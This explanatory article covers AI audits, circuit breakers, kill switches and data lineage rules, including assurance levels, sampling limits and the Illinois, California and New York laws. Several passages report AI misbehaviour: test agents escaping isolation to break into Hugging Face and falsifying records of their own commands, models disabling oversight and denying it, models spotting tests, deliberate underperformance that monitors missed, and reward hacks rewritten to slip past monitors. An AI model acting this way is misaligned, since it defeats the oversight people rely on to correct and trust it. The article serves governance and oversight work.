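# Mandatory AI audits, incident circuit breakers and data lineage rules

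## What AI audits, circuit breakers and data lineage rules are

AI audits, circuit breakers and data lineage rules are three legal tools for governing artificial intelligence (AI). In an AI audit, an auditor examines an AI system or its developer against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. A circuit breaker is a pause that an operator or an authority sets up in advance to start when a stated condition occurs. Whoever sets it up expects to reset it. Data lineage is the recorded chain from source data, through each processing step, to a trained model and the models that others make from it. The ideas come from different fields. Companies have long hired auditors to check their accounts, stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, and managers of large databases keep lineage records so they can explain a wrong figure.

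Each tool addresses a different failure of oversight. Audits are for cases where regulators cannot see inside a company, circuit breakers for cases where harm develops faster than regulators can respond, and data lineage rules for cases where nobody can trace a fault to its source.

### Models, agents and frontier developers

A model is a large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers (often many billions) that the developer adjusts during training. Inference means running the finished model to get an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can do this, so whether a model can be stopped depends largely on who has copies. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights private and sells access over the internet, while the developer of an open-weight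 model publishes the weights for anyone to copy and cannot recall those copies.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes AI agents as systems that take actions on their own, in pursuit of complex goals, with only limited human oversight. An agent combines a model with ordinary software that carries out what the model proposes. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) gives the example of a model instructed to send an email. The model only produces a request, and the program that holds the email account sends the message. Somebody can therefore stop the agent at the program, by revoking a password or closing an account, even if the model keeps producing requests.

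Most proposals for the three tools concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. Lawmakers tend to prefer thresholds that a company can check in its own records. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. Congress, would generally cover systems whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. A draft federal bill summarised in *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* would apply from 10^26 computing operations in training and $50 million in annual revenue, with heavier duties from $500 million. According to that commentary, the lower tier is nearly empty because almost every developer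 either meets the higher threshold or falls outside the bill.

### Audits and the closed company

Outsiders can test the products a developer sells, but they cannot see how the company trained them, how well it guards the model weights, what its internal tests found, or which models its staff use but never release. Brundage and colleagues report that most third-party assessments rely on public information and public products. When a developer gives assessors more access, it usually does so under a private contract, and it can influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor may publish.

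Some of this secrecy is legitimate. A detailed account of how a model might help someone make a biological weapon could itself help that person, so a duty to publish everything would be a poor remedy. In an audit, the auditor instead sees confidential material under controlled terms and publishes a conclusion that others can rely on. Brundage and colleagues, who advocate such audits, use the term to cover both verification and evaluation. Verification checks whether a particular claim is true, such as a company's report of how much computing power it used for a training run. Evaluation measures the properties of a system or an organisation, such as how readily a model helps with a cyberattack.

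An audit's value depends on who conducts it and what they can see. An independent auditor comes from outside the audited company and has no financial or other stake in the result. This independence is hard to arrange because companies commonly pay their own auditors. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, gives the example of credit rating agencies, which took fees from the banks whose securities they rated and gave top grades to many shaky mortgage products before the financial crisis. Lorica is generally cautious about new regulation but favours giving independent evaluators access to internal models and safety procedures.

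The assurance level of an audit is how much confidence its conclusion warrants, given the auditor's access and evidence. For example, one auditor may have only sent questions to a public chatbot, while another has read internal records and interviewed staff. If both report that they found no serious problem, the second report deserves much more weight, but a reader cannot know this without knowing the assurance levels.

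### Circuit breakers, kill switches and stop orders

Courts and agencies need time to gather evidence, hear the parties and issue an order. Perez finds that existing institutions can stop a system once its harm is visible, especially when the harm is public. They do much worse with catastrophic harms that unfold before anyone can gather evidence, and with small harms that need stopping before they add up.

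An incident in July 2026 shows the problem of speed. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of about 1,200 agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. The agents found a way to communicate and reached the open internet, and about 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it with its own defences, rather than on a regulator's order, without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

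A circuit breaker moves the decision to a time before the emergency. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, describes circuit breakers as automatic measures that operators put in place beforehand and design for quick reset, and compares them with trading halts, the automatic disconnection of power grids and the rapid shutdown of nuclear reactors. The condition that starts the pause, or the evidence that permits an authority to order one, is the trigger. In a design that *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) sets out for markets in which many agents deal with one another, a sudden jump in transactions between agents could be a trigger. The response would come in steps, from limits on a few fast-moving agents up to a pause of all non-essential activity, and full operation would resume once someone had classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. *Risks and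 Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise proposes tiered breakers on the model of the stock market. These are designs, and whether they would work among real agents is a separate matter. (Researchers also use "circuit breaker" for a technique of training models to break off harmful output, which has nothing to do with the legal tool.)

Public debate often confuses circuit breakers with kill switches and stop orders. A kill switch is the technical ability to shut down an AI system. A stop order is a command from a public authority to halt, limit or withdraw a system. Despite its title, the AI Kill Switch Act includes both. It would require companies to maintain the means to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend risky accounts and shut the system down, and it would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to use those means after a serious incident.

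The ability to shut down a model and the legal authority to order a shutdown can exist separately. A company may be able to shut down a model when no official has clear authority to demand it, or an official may issue an order that the company's controls cannot carry out as written. In June 2026 the U.S. Commerce Department directed Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic had no way to sort users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everybody. Perez objects to the phrase "kill switch" partly because it suggests that the task is to build a reliable button, when the law must also settle who may press it, on what evidence, and who answers for a mistake.

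A circuit breaker works without anyone having to decide at the moment of danger, unlike a stop order. It is also temporary and often partial, unlike a kill switch. It is easy to reset, which is also a weakness. Gruetzemacher would keep breakers mainly for accidents, in which systems move too fast or depend on each other too closely and the trouble ends once the connection breaks. A quick reset could restore the danger if an AI system is actively working to defeat human control. For such cases, Gruetzemacher prefers deliberate measures that officials authorise and keep in force until they have verified that the threat is gone.

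### Data lineage and the untraceable fault

A developer may train a model on billions of documents or images, and the finished weights don't record which items produced a given behaviour. The developer may then alter the model, and other companies may build on it. When something goes wrong later, an investigator needs to know what data the original model was trained on.

The standard example is LAION-5B, an image collection in which Stanford researchers found child sexual abuse material after developers had already used it to train image generators. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) recounts that the Stanford report recommended that developers retire models trained on the collection and stop distributing them where feasible. Following that advice required knowing which models those were. People can use lineage records to trace a fault back to its source, or to trace a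 tainted source forward to every model that used it. The forward search has to include model derivatives, which are models made by copying another model, training it further, or training a new model on its outputs.

Lineage records also guard against the risk that a company tests one version of a system and puts a slightly different one into service. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of engineering practice, explains that reliable lineage shows whether the data, code, settings and model that passed the tests are the ones now running.

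Papers define "provenance" and "lineage" differently. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) uses "provenance" for the origin of data and "lineage" for how it changes over time, and notes that people confuse the two. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses "provenance" more broadly, to cover lineage, ownership and legal rights. For legal purposes, it is simpler to treat data provenance (where data came from and on what terms a developer may use it) as part of lineage, because a regulator tracing a fault needs the origin and the later steps in a single chain.

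### How these tools differ from other kinds of regulation

*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that U.S. state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, and that the media describe them all as "AI legislation". The label covers rules that work in very different ways.

Rules on AI audits, circuit breakers and data lineage require a company to let someone inspect its systems, to be able to halt them, or to keep records. They differ from rules on conduct, which state what a person or a system may do, such as the prohibitions in nearly every U.S. state on sexual deepfakes of people who have not consented. Audit, circuit breaker and data lineage rules take their standard of acceptable behaviour from another statute, a technical norm, or the company's own safety policy. An audit can therefore confirm that a company fully followed its policy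 even if the policy was weak. Brundage and colleagues accept this, and write that auditing needs meaningful safety and security standards and strong incentives to comply. *Against AI Half Measures* is more critical, arguing that transparency does not produce accountability on its own and that lawmakers must draw substantive lines. That argument does not show that audits or records are useless, but it does mean that they cannot replace a decision about what to forbid.

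An AI licence would require a developer to get permission before releasing a model, much as a drug company needs a regulator's approval before selling a new medicine. The U.S. government has so far declined to create one. Executive Order 14,409, of June 2026, states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. An audit requirement is weaker than a licence unless the law also makes release depend on the auditor's finding.

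Under liability law, people sue after harm has occurred and a court decides whether the company must pay, as in the wrongful-death suits against OpenAI over ChatGPT. Audits are a form of risk regulation, which tries to reduce harm beforehand. Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, warns that risk regulation typically does not compensate injured people, and that the light version now common for AI lacks the feedback about new harms that lawsuits give the legal system. Lorica points out a difficulty with liability too, that when an application causes harm, a court must distinguish a defect in the underlying model from a mistake by the company that deployed it. Good lineage records would help the court make that distinction but would not settle it.

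Voluntary commitments are promises a company makes without being legally required to. In June 2026 OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, though under protest. Perez notes that the government's leverage rested on voluntary agreements. A company that keeps such a promise this year may drop it next year. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* therefore calls for mandatory audits by certified outside groups, with civil and criminal penalties for serious non-compliance.

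A comprehensive AI law is a single statute that sets duties across many uses and risks. The best-known example, the European Union's AI Act, overlaps with the three tools. For instance, it requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. A legislature that passes the three tools separately is choosing to start with narrower rules, and it can still pass a broader law later.

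### How the tools depend on one another

Records give auditors evidence. Brundage and colleagues include the history of a model and its relatives, along with training documentation, in the material that a company may need to open to an auditor. Without it, an auditor has to rely on the company's account of what went into the model. Auditors can also test a circuit breaker or kill switch by triggering it under controlled conditions and checking whether the whole system halts. Lineage matters for shutdowns too, because shutting down one model does not stop a derivative with the same fault on another company's computers.

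A serious incident can require both stopping an AI system and auditing it. Several laws and bills impose duties after a critical safety incident, an event serious enough that a statute requires the developer to report it. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company that received a stop order would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (measurements and logs from a running system) and confirm that it had carried out the order. Homeland Security would then verify this through an audit, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. Brundage and colleagues also want a new audit after a serious incident, in addition to the periodic ones, because the earlier conclusion may no longer hold.

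Poor lineage records can spoil an audit and mislead whoever must decide whether to stop a system. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* points out that developers have reasons to keep lineage obscure: licences may forbid them to disclose training data, their methods may be trade secrets, and disclosure may expose them to lawsuits. The system may also interfere. Perez cites experiments in which models covertly disabled their oversight mechanisms and then denied it. A lineage rule that lets a developer or its agents rewrite the log unnoticed would leave the auditor with little reliable evidence, so engineers have moved toward records that reveal any later change.

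## How an AI audit is carried out

An AI audit goes through roughly the same stages as an audit of company accounts. The company and the auditor first agree on the audit's scope and criteria. The company then opens its systems and records, and the auditor gathers evidence and reaches a conclusion. Finally, the two sides publish some version of the conclusion and address the findings. Financial auditors have detailed standards for this work, but *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, September 2026) reported that AI auditors still had none for what a rigorous audit involves.

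### Setting the scope and criteria

The scope of an audit defines which systems, risks and activities the auditor will examine. An auditor may ask whether the company followed its own safety policy, whether a model has a dangerous capability, or whether the company's controls work, and each question needs its own evidence.

Suppose a company's policy requires it to test each new model for hacking ability and to get a committee's approval before release. To check compliance, the auditor reads the test records and the committee's decision, and asks staff whether the review happened as documented. To measure hacking ability, the auditor has to test the model, preferably a version without safeguards, because a model that refuses to write an attack may still be able to write one. To check the safeguards, the auditor puts them back and tries to get past them.

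A company could pass a check of whether it followed its own policy by running a weak test and holding a five-minute meeting. Nobody would know whether the model can hack or whether the safeguards would stop a determined user. Brundage and colleagues point out that strong controls may keep a model with worrying abilities at low risk. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry association, likewise distinguishes between assessing capabilities and assessing the measures meant to contain them.

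An auditor who only confirms a company's monitoring figures can miss a serious gap, as the July break-in at Hugging Face shows. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) notes OpenAI's report that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic. However, the monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on the hacking tests from which the agents escaped.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure that examines both how an organisation built a system and what the system produces, because each gives useful but incomplete evidence. The procedure consists of a chart of responsibilities, interview questions for each group involved, a scoring rubric and a report template. The researchers tried it on a document-tagging tool at a private firm and a housing allocation tool at a public agency. They did not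 try to show that a good process causes good results, so a high score for process cannot replace a test of the system.

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company, because accurate findings about one product can give a misleading picture of the rest. An auditor who examined only the flagship chatbot might find it well controlled and secure, but miss that staff use a riskier internal model with broader permissions, or that the model weights sit on a poorly protected server.

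Audit criteria may come from laws, technical standards or the company's own commitments, but there is little agreement on them. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing integrated AI systems, identified more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 qualities. Over half the documents it reviewed did not specify the auditor's role, and about two thirds of the audits were only concepts or proposals. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also reports little agreement on the protocol and scope of external assessments.

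An auditor who picks the criteria after seeing the results can make almost any system pass. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for planning AI evaluations, therefore has evaluators register their plan in advance and justify any departure from it, which makes selective reporting easier to spot. Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, proposes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that evaluators start from the developer's own safety claims and try to verify or falsify them.

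### Choosing and paying the auditor

To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in companies they audit, forbid payment that depends on the findings, and limit how much an audit firm earns from any one client. Other professions set that limit at about 10% or 15% of annual fees. With so few frontier developers, a specialist AI auditor might struggle to stay below it.

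Even an auditor paid a fixed fee may hope to be invited back. Bak-Coleman (2026) objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1, a voluntary independence standard for evaluators, cannot stop companies from using future access as leverage. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund. That would make auditors less financially dependent on the companies, but the companies would still control access unless a law or contract guaranteed it.

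Auditors also need a wide range of skills. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team must include a counterpart for every role on the development team, because people can't audit a job they don't understand. Few organisations have all those people. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could hire specialists, for example in biological weapons or network security, and take responsibility for the whole audit.

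### What queries, internal records and staff can reveal

Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs to a model and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes while producing an answer.

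Queries alone can prove that a model has a dangerous capability. If the model writes a working attack program, the auditor hardly needs to examine the model's internals. Queries are much worse at proving that a capability is absent, because a more skilful prompt might bring it out or the model might be performing below its ability.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured what deeper access adds to an audit. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied each auditor's size, number of queries and access to the model's internals. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than internal access in estimating how differently a classifier treated two groups. But internal access was decisive in detecting whether a developer had passed off the response to one input as the response to another.

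The researchers also tested lie detection on four large language models. The first level of internal access made the biggest difference, but more access did not always help with kinds of lie that were not in the auditing network's training data. The fairness and substitution experiments used small classifiers the researchers had built, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to frontier models. The experiments still suggest that the right level of access depends on what the auditor is trying to find out. Goyal and colleagues also cite an exercise in which a team with access to a model's weights and training data uncovered the model's hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

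Internal logs show what a model did in ordinary use and how the company responded. Training records can also matter, because a test of the finished model could miss a problem that appeared earlier. According to work that Charnock and colleagues cite, a model may plan openly to deceive its developers midway through training and then stop showing signs of it. Logs of a model's reasoning are especially useful. In one set of experiments by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, monitors caught an average of 80% of the misbehaviour when they could read the model's reasoning and 52% when they could not.

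Logs can be incomplete or false. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. They estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. Some agents had also learned to falsify the record of their own commands, and this affected roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators reviewed.

Interviews can reveal what nobody wrote down, such as which approvals staff treat as a formality. They also help an auditor find the right documents. Chiodo told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents is as stuck as one with none, and that auditors "need access to people, primarily". But employees may fear for their jobs or change how they talk when an auditor is in the room. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend combining system access, interviews and documents, so that auditors can check each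 against the others.

### Keeping the company's secrets

Deep access creates risks for the developer. Somebody could steal model weights through an auditor's poorly protected network, or an auditor could take what they learned to a rival. One way to reduce these risks is an embedded assessment, in which auditors have access comparable to that of employees and usually work in the developer's offices. The developer can issue them managed laptops, log what they open, screen what they take away and impose a waiting period before they join a competitor.

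Some of these precautions could interfere with the audit. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that negotiators had discussed having company employees observe the evaluators at work. This might stop a leak, but it could also make staff less willing to speak freely.

The auditor also has to keep its test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train its next model on them and make the test worthless. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that hide the auditor's questions from the company and the company's model from the auditor's network. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried software that does this, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

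### The four assurance levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, the auditor relies less on what the company says and checks more of it directly. Each level includes the access given at the levels below it.

| Level | Time | Main access | What could still escape the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with some safeguards on or off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; intentional concealment |
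| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training and testing logs; records of computing use and decisions; interviews across departments | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
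| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; hardware checks; short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

The proposal sets AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and calls for the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. Its rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. In January the researchers considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

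*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes the scope of audits at AAL-2 and above as the most expansive in the existing literature, but adds that nobody had yet proposed auditing whether a company's people understand the systems they build. That omission becomes more serious as AI does more of the research.

Real audits don't always fit the assurance levels. In the Hugging Face investigation, three researchers received internal transcripts that an AAL-1 audit would not normally include, but they had only six days. OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions in advance, the researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to review, and their AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000 in computing credits.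 An audit can therefore have deep access in one area but a very narrow scope overall, and a single assurance level would not show this.

### What 300 random checks can show

Auditors cannot read every record, so they take samples. Suppose 1% of a company's deployments break a rule, and an auditor picks 300 at random. The chance that all 300 are clean is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the auditor has about a 95% chance of finding at least one breach. This holds whether the company has 30,000 deployments or 30 million, as long as the total is much larger than the sample.

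A clean sample of 300 deployments is good evidence that the breach rate is below 1%, but much weaker evidence about rarer failures. If 0.1% of deployments break the rule, 300 checks have a 26% chance of finding a breach. Even one breach might be too many if it could cause a catastrophe, but at that rate a company with a million deployments would have 1,000, and the auditor would probably see none of them.

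The calculation also assumes that every deployment had the same chance of selection. Suppose 100 of the company's 10,000 deployments break the rule, and all 100 are internal tools. If the company gives the auditor a list of only its customer products, the auditor will find no breach in 300 checks or in 3,000. This can happen without anyone lying, because the person who made the list may not have known about the internal tools. At AAL-2, the auditor assumes that the sampled areas are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. The auditor can rely less on these assumptions by drawing the sample from a complete log and comparing that log with independent evidence, such as records of the computing power the company used.

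A model that behaves differently when tested causes a similar error. Suppose it breaks a rule in 1% of ordinary uses, but recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves well in those. Its breach rate in tests is then 0.1%, so the auditor's chance of seeing a breach in 300 tests falls from 95% to 26%. Getting that chance back to 95% would take about 3,000 tests. If the model recognises every test, more testing won't reveal a breach.

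There is evidence that models can detect signs that they are being tested. Researchers at the nonprofit Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer apparent AI-lab employees more cautiously. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones did not. During the training of OpenAI's o3, the share of cases in which the model's reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to over 20%. OpenAI also found that its Astra model, when prompted to, could deliberately underperform without its monitors detecting it.

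Chiodo would respond by sampling a model's behavior when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of real use don't help anyone anticipate new problems. Records of ordinary use are hard for a model to game but contain few emergencies. Auditors can stage an emergency instead, though the model may recognize the test.

An audit's findings also depend on how hard the test is. Anthropic reported that its training monitors reliably caught about 90% of known "reward hacks", tricks that earn a model a high score without doing the task. When the company let a model see the monitor's reasoning and rewrite its hacks, around 40% of those tested fell below the threshold for severity. Anthropic considers this second test unrealistically hard. Even so, an auditor who reported only the first figure would overstate the reliability of a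 control that has to work against a persistent opponent.

### Reaching and publishing a conclusion

An audit's conclusion should claim no more than the evidence supports. After three weeks of queries, an auditor can say that the tests found no sign that a model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack, but not that the model is unable to help. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the audit report state its scope, any exclusions, the assurance level, the conclusions and the reasoning. They would also let the company correct factual errors in a draft, and have the auditor draw an unfavourable inference if the company refuses access without a good reason.

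Developers and evaluators disagree most about publication. According to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. The heads of both companies had publicly endorsed editorial independence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company would not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable, but would keep the right to remove proprietary, privileged or security-sensitive information. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

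A workable rule has to deal with information that is both secret and important to safety. Charnock and colleagues would give the company a narrow right to redact and have the evaluator say whether the missing material affects the conclusions, so that readers know how far to trust the published version. Brundage and colleagues would also give the full text to the company's board and, in some cases, to a regulator. Some details should not be published at all. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, as summarised by UK AISI, favours openness about methods but would withhold material such as test data on biological weapons.

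The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that evaluators should disclose what access they had and on what terms. It also asks companies to let evaluators report where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.

### Following up before the audit goes stale

Publishing an audit does not by itself fix the problems it finds, so Charnock and colleagues want a senior employee to answer for the company's response and a public plan that says which recommendations the company will adopt. Evaluators should take serious unresolved problems to the board and, as the audit system matures, to a government body. They should also test the company's fixes, because fixing one problem can create another.

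Models change so quickly that an audit's conclusion may be outdated before anyone acts on it. If a developer replaces its model every month, an annual audit of one version describes the current product for about one month in twelve. An AAL-2 audit takes months, so the company might withdraw the audited version before the report comes out. Smaller changes, such as giving a model a new tool or relaxing a filter, can also make an audit outdated. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* adds that the same input can produce different outputs even without an update, so passing a test once is weak evidence.

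Brundage and colleagues would match the timing of each check to how fast its subject changes. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, examine new releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitor settings automatically. Each conclusion would list the model version and safeguards it depends on, and would lapse or drop to a lower level if these changed materially. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count as material. A threshold set too low would have auditors recertifying trivial updates, while one set too high would leave certificates in force for systems that had changed significantly.

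Charnock and colleagues prefer a permanent presence, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. They compare it to nuclear power in the United States, where the regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant. A permanent team can investigate a change immediately and learns how the company works. Its members may also become friends with the company's staff, and Edwards calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". Having colleagues based outside the company review the team's findings would reduce that risk. Unannounced visits are another option, although the company would still need some time to vet the auditors and arrange secure access.

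In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its internal agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted safety researchers who said the programme fell far short of what the company had promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praised the choice of assessors but also said their access fell far short of what OpenAI had promised.

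### Who would oversee the auditors

When each auditor uses different methods and negotiates different access, readers cannot easily tell a careful audit from a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal. The AI body would be a non-profit that writes audit standards, accredits auditors, inspects their work and withdraws accreditation from those who do poor work. The government would give final approval to the standards. Private firms would still carry out the audits, because the researchers doubt that most governments could hire enough experts or keep pace with the technology.

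*Comprehension Audits* describes a related 2026 proposal by Hadfield and Clark, under which governments would license private regulators to verify that developers comply with the rules. Several voluntary efforts already do part of this work. The AEF-1 checklist sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. NAAIMES (2026), from an international network of government AI institutes, offers guidance to third-party evaluators, but neither it nor AEF-1 provides a way to disqualify bad auditors.

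An oversight board could make audits more comparable and punish negligence, but it would have to write many of its standards while the methods were still changing. It also would not remove the underlying conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that financial auditors have continued to struggle with such conflicts, and with procedures that miss the larger problem, even after reforms created a board to oversee them.

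## What audit laws and proposals require

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. California and New York rely mainly on disclosure, and the federal government on voluntary promises. The European Union lets companies do most assessments themselves, but outside bodies can block a few kinds of system.

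### Illinois and the annual audit

The Illinois bill, SB 315, had support from both parties, passing the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. It became the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Its audit duty applies to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting their affiliates. The operations include later training that adapts an existing model. A smaller company with an equally powerful model must publish basic facts about it but does not need an auditor.

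The auditor checks compliance with one section of the Act, which requires a company to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", its plan for managing catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company decides that a model has dangerous abilities, reviews its safeguards before release and protects unreleased weights. The section also requires a report on each new model and regular summaries of the risks from models the company uses internally.

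The Act lists the topics a framework must cover, but the company decides how much risk is acceptable and which safeguards are sufficient. The auditor therefore mainly checks whether the company followed its own framework. The company may also change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. An auditor could find full compliance two years in a row even though the company weakened its safeguards in between.

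Incident reporting is in a different section, so the audit duty does not directly cover it. An auditor would probably look at incidents anyway, because the framework has to explain how the company identifies and responds to them.

The auditor and the company cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must also have demonstrated competence, including experience working with specialists in frontier-model safety. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one the next year. The Act does not limit how much of an audit firm's income can come from one client, although Brundage and colleagues recommend such a limit. It also creates no body to accredit auditors or inspect their work. It requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which hardly exist yet for frontier AI.

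The company must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of everything it published under the Act. To protect its secrets, the company may restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read the materials on its premises. The Act does not mention access to the models or interviews with staff. An auditor could argue that checking a promised safeguard requires testing it, but the Act has no procedure for settling such a dispute. If the auditor only reads documents, the audit will not meet even AAL-1, the lowest assurance level, which requires both model access and staff interviews.

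The audit report must state whether the company substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. It must also describe the audit's methods, the information the auditor reviewed and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

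The company itself may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it has to describe and justify what it removed as far as secrecy allows. The agency and the attorney general can ask for access to the report, but the company may redact that version too. Another clause exempts any unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public records requests. The Illinois General Assembly apparently expected the state to hold some unredacted reports, but the audit clause does not entitle the state to one.

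A company that fails to get an audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the largest developers it is a far smaller share. Such companies may care less about the penalty than about the embarrassment of publishing a bad report.

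Suppose a company promises in its framework that a safety committee will approve every release, and the auditor finds two releases the committee never saw. The auditor reports the deviations and can recommend changes, but the company doesn't have to follow the recommendations, and both models can stay on the market. But violating its own framework is a separate violation with the same maximum penalties, so the attorney general could use the report as evidence in a lawsuit.

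If the federal government adopts its own audit rule, a company may be able to follow that rule instead of the Illinois one. The state agency would first have to decide that the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter. The federal audit would also have to cover incident reporting, which the Illinois audit clause does not mention.

### Outside review in California and New York

Illinois lawmakers borrowed most of their Act from the two states that had already passed similar laws. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes closely matching definitions, thresholds and structure in all three states' laws. It lists the mandatory audit as the most notable Illinois addition.

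California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also say in their report on each new model how far outside evaluators were involved. A company could meet this reporting requirement by saying that no outsider had tested the model.

State officials do some of the outside review. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that SB 53 leaves companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence because they have much of the technical expertise, while public bodies verify their claims. But an official who receives only a company's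 summary has little to check it against, and an auditor's report could fill that gap.

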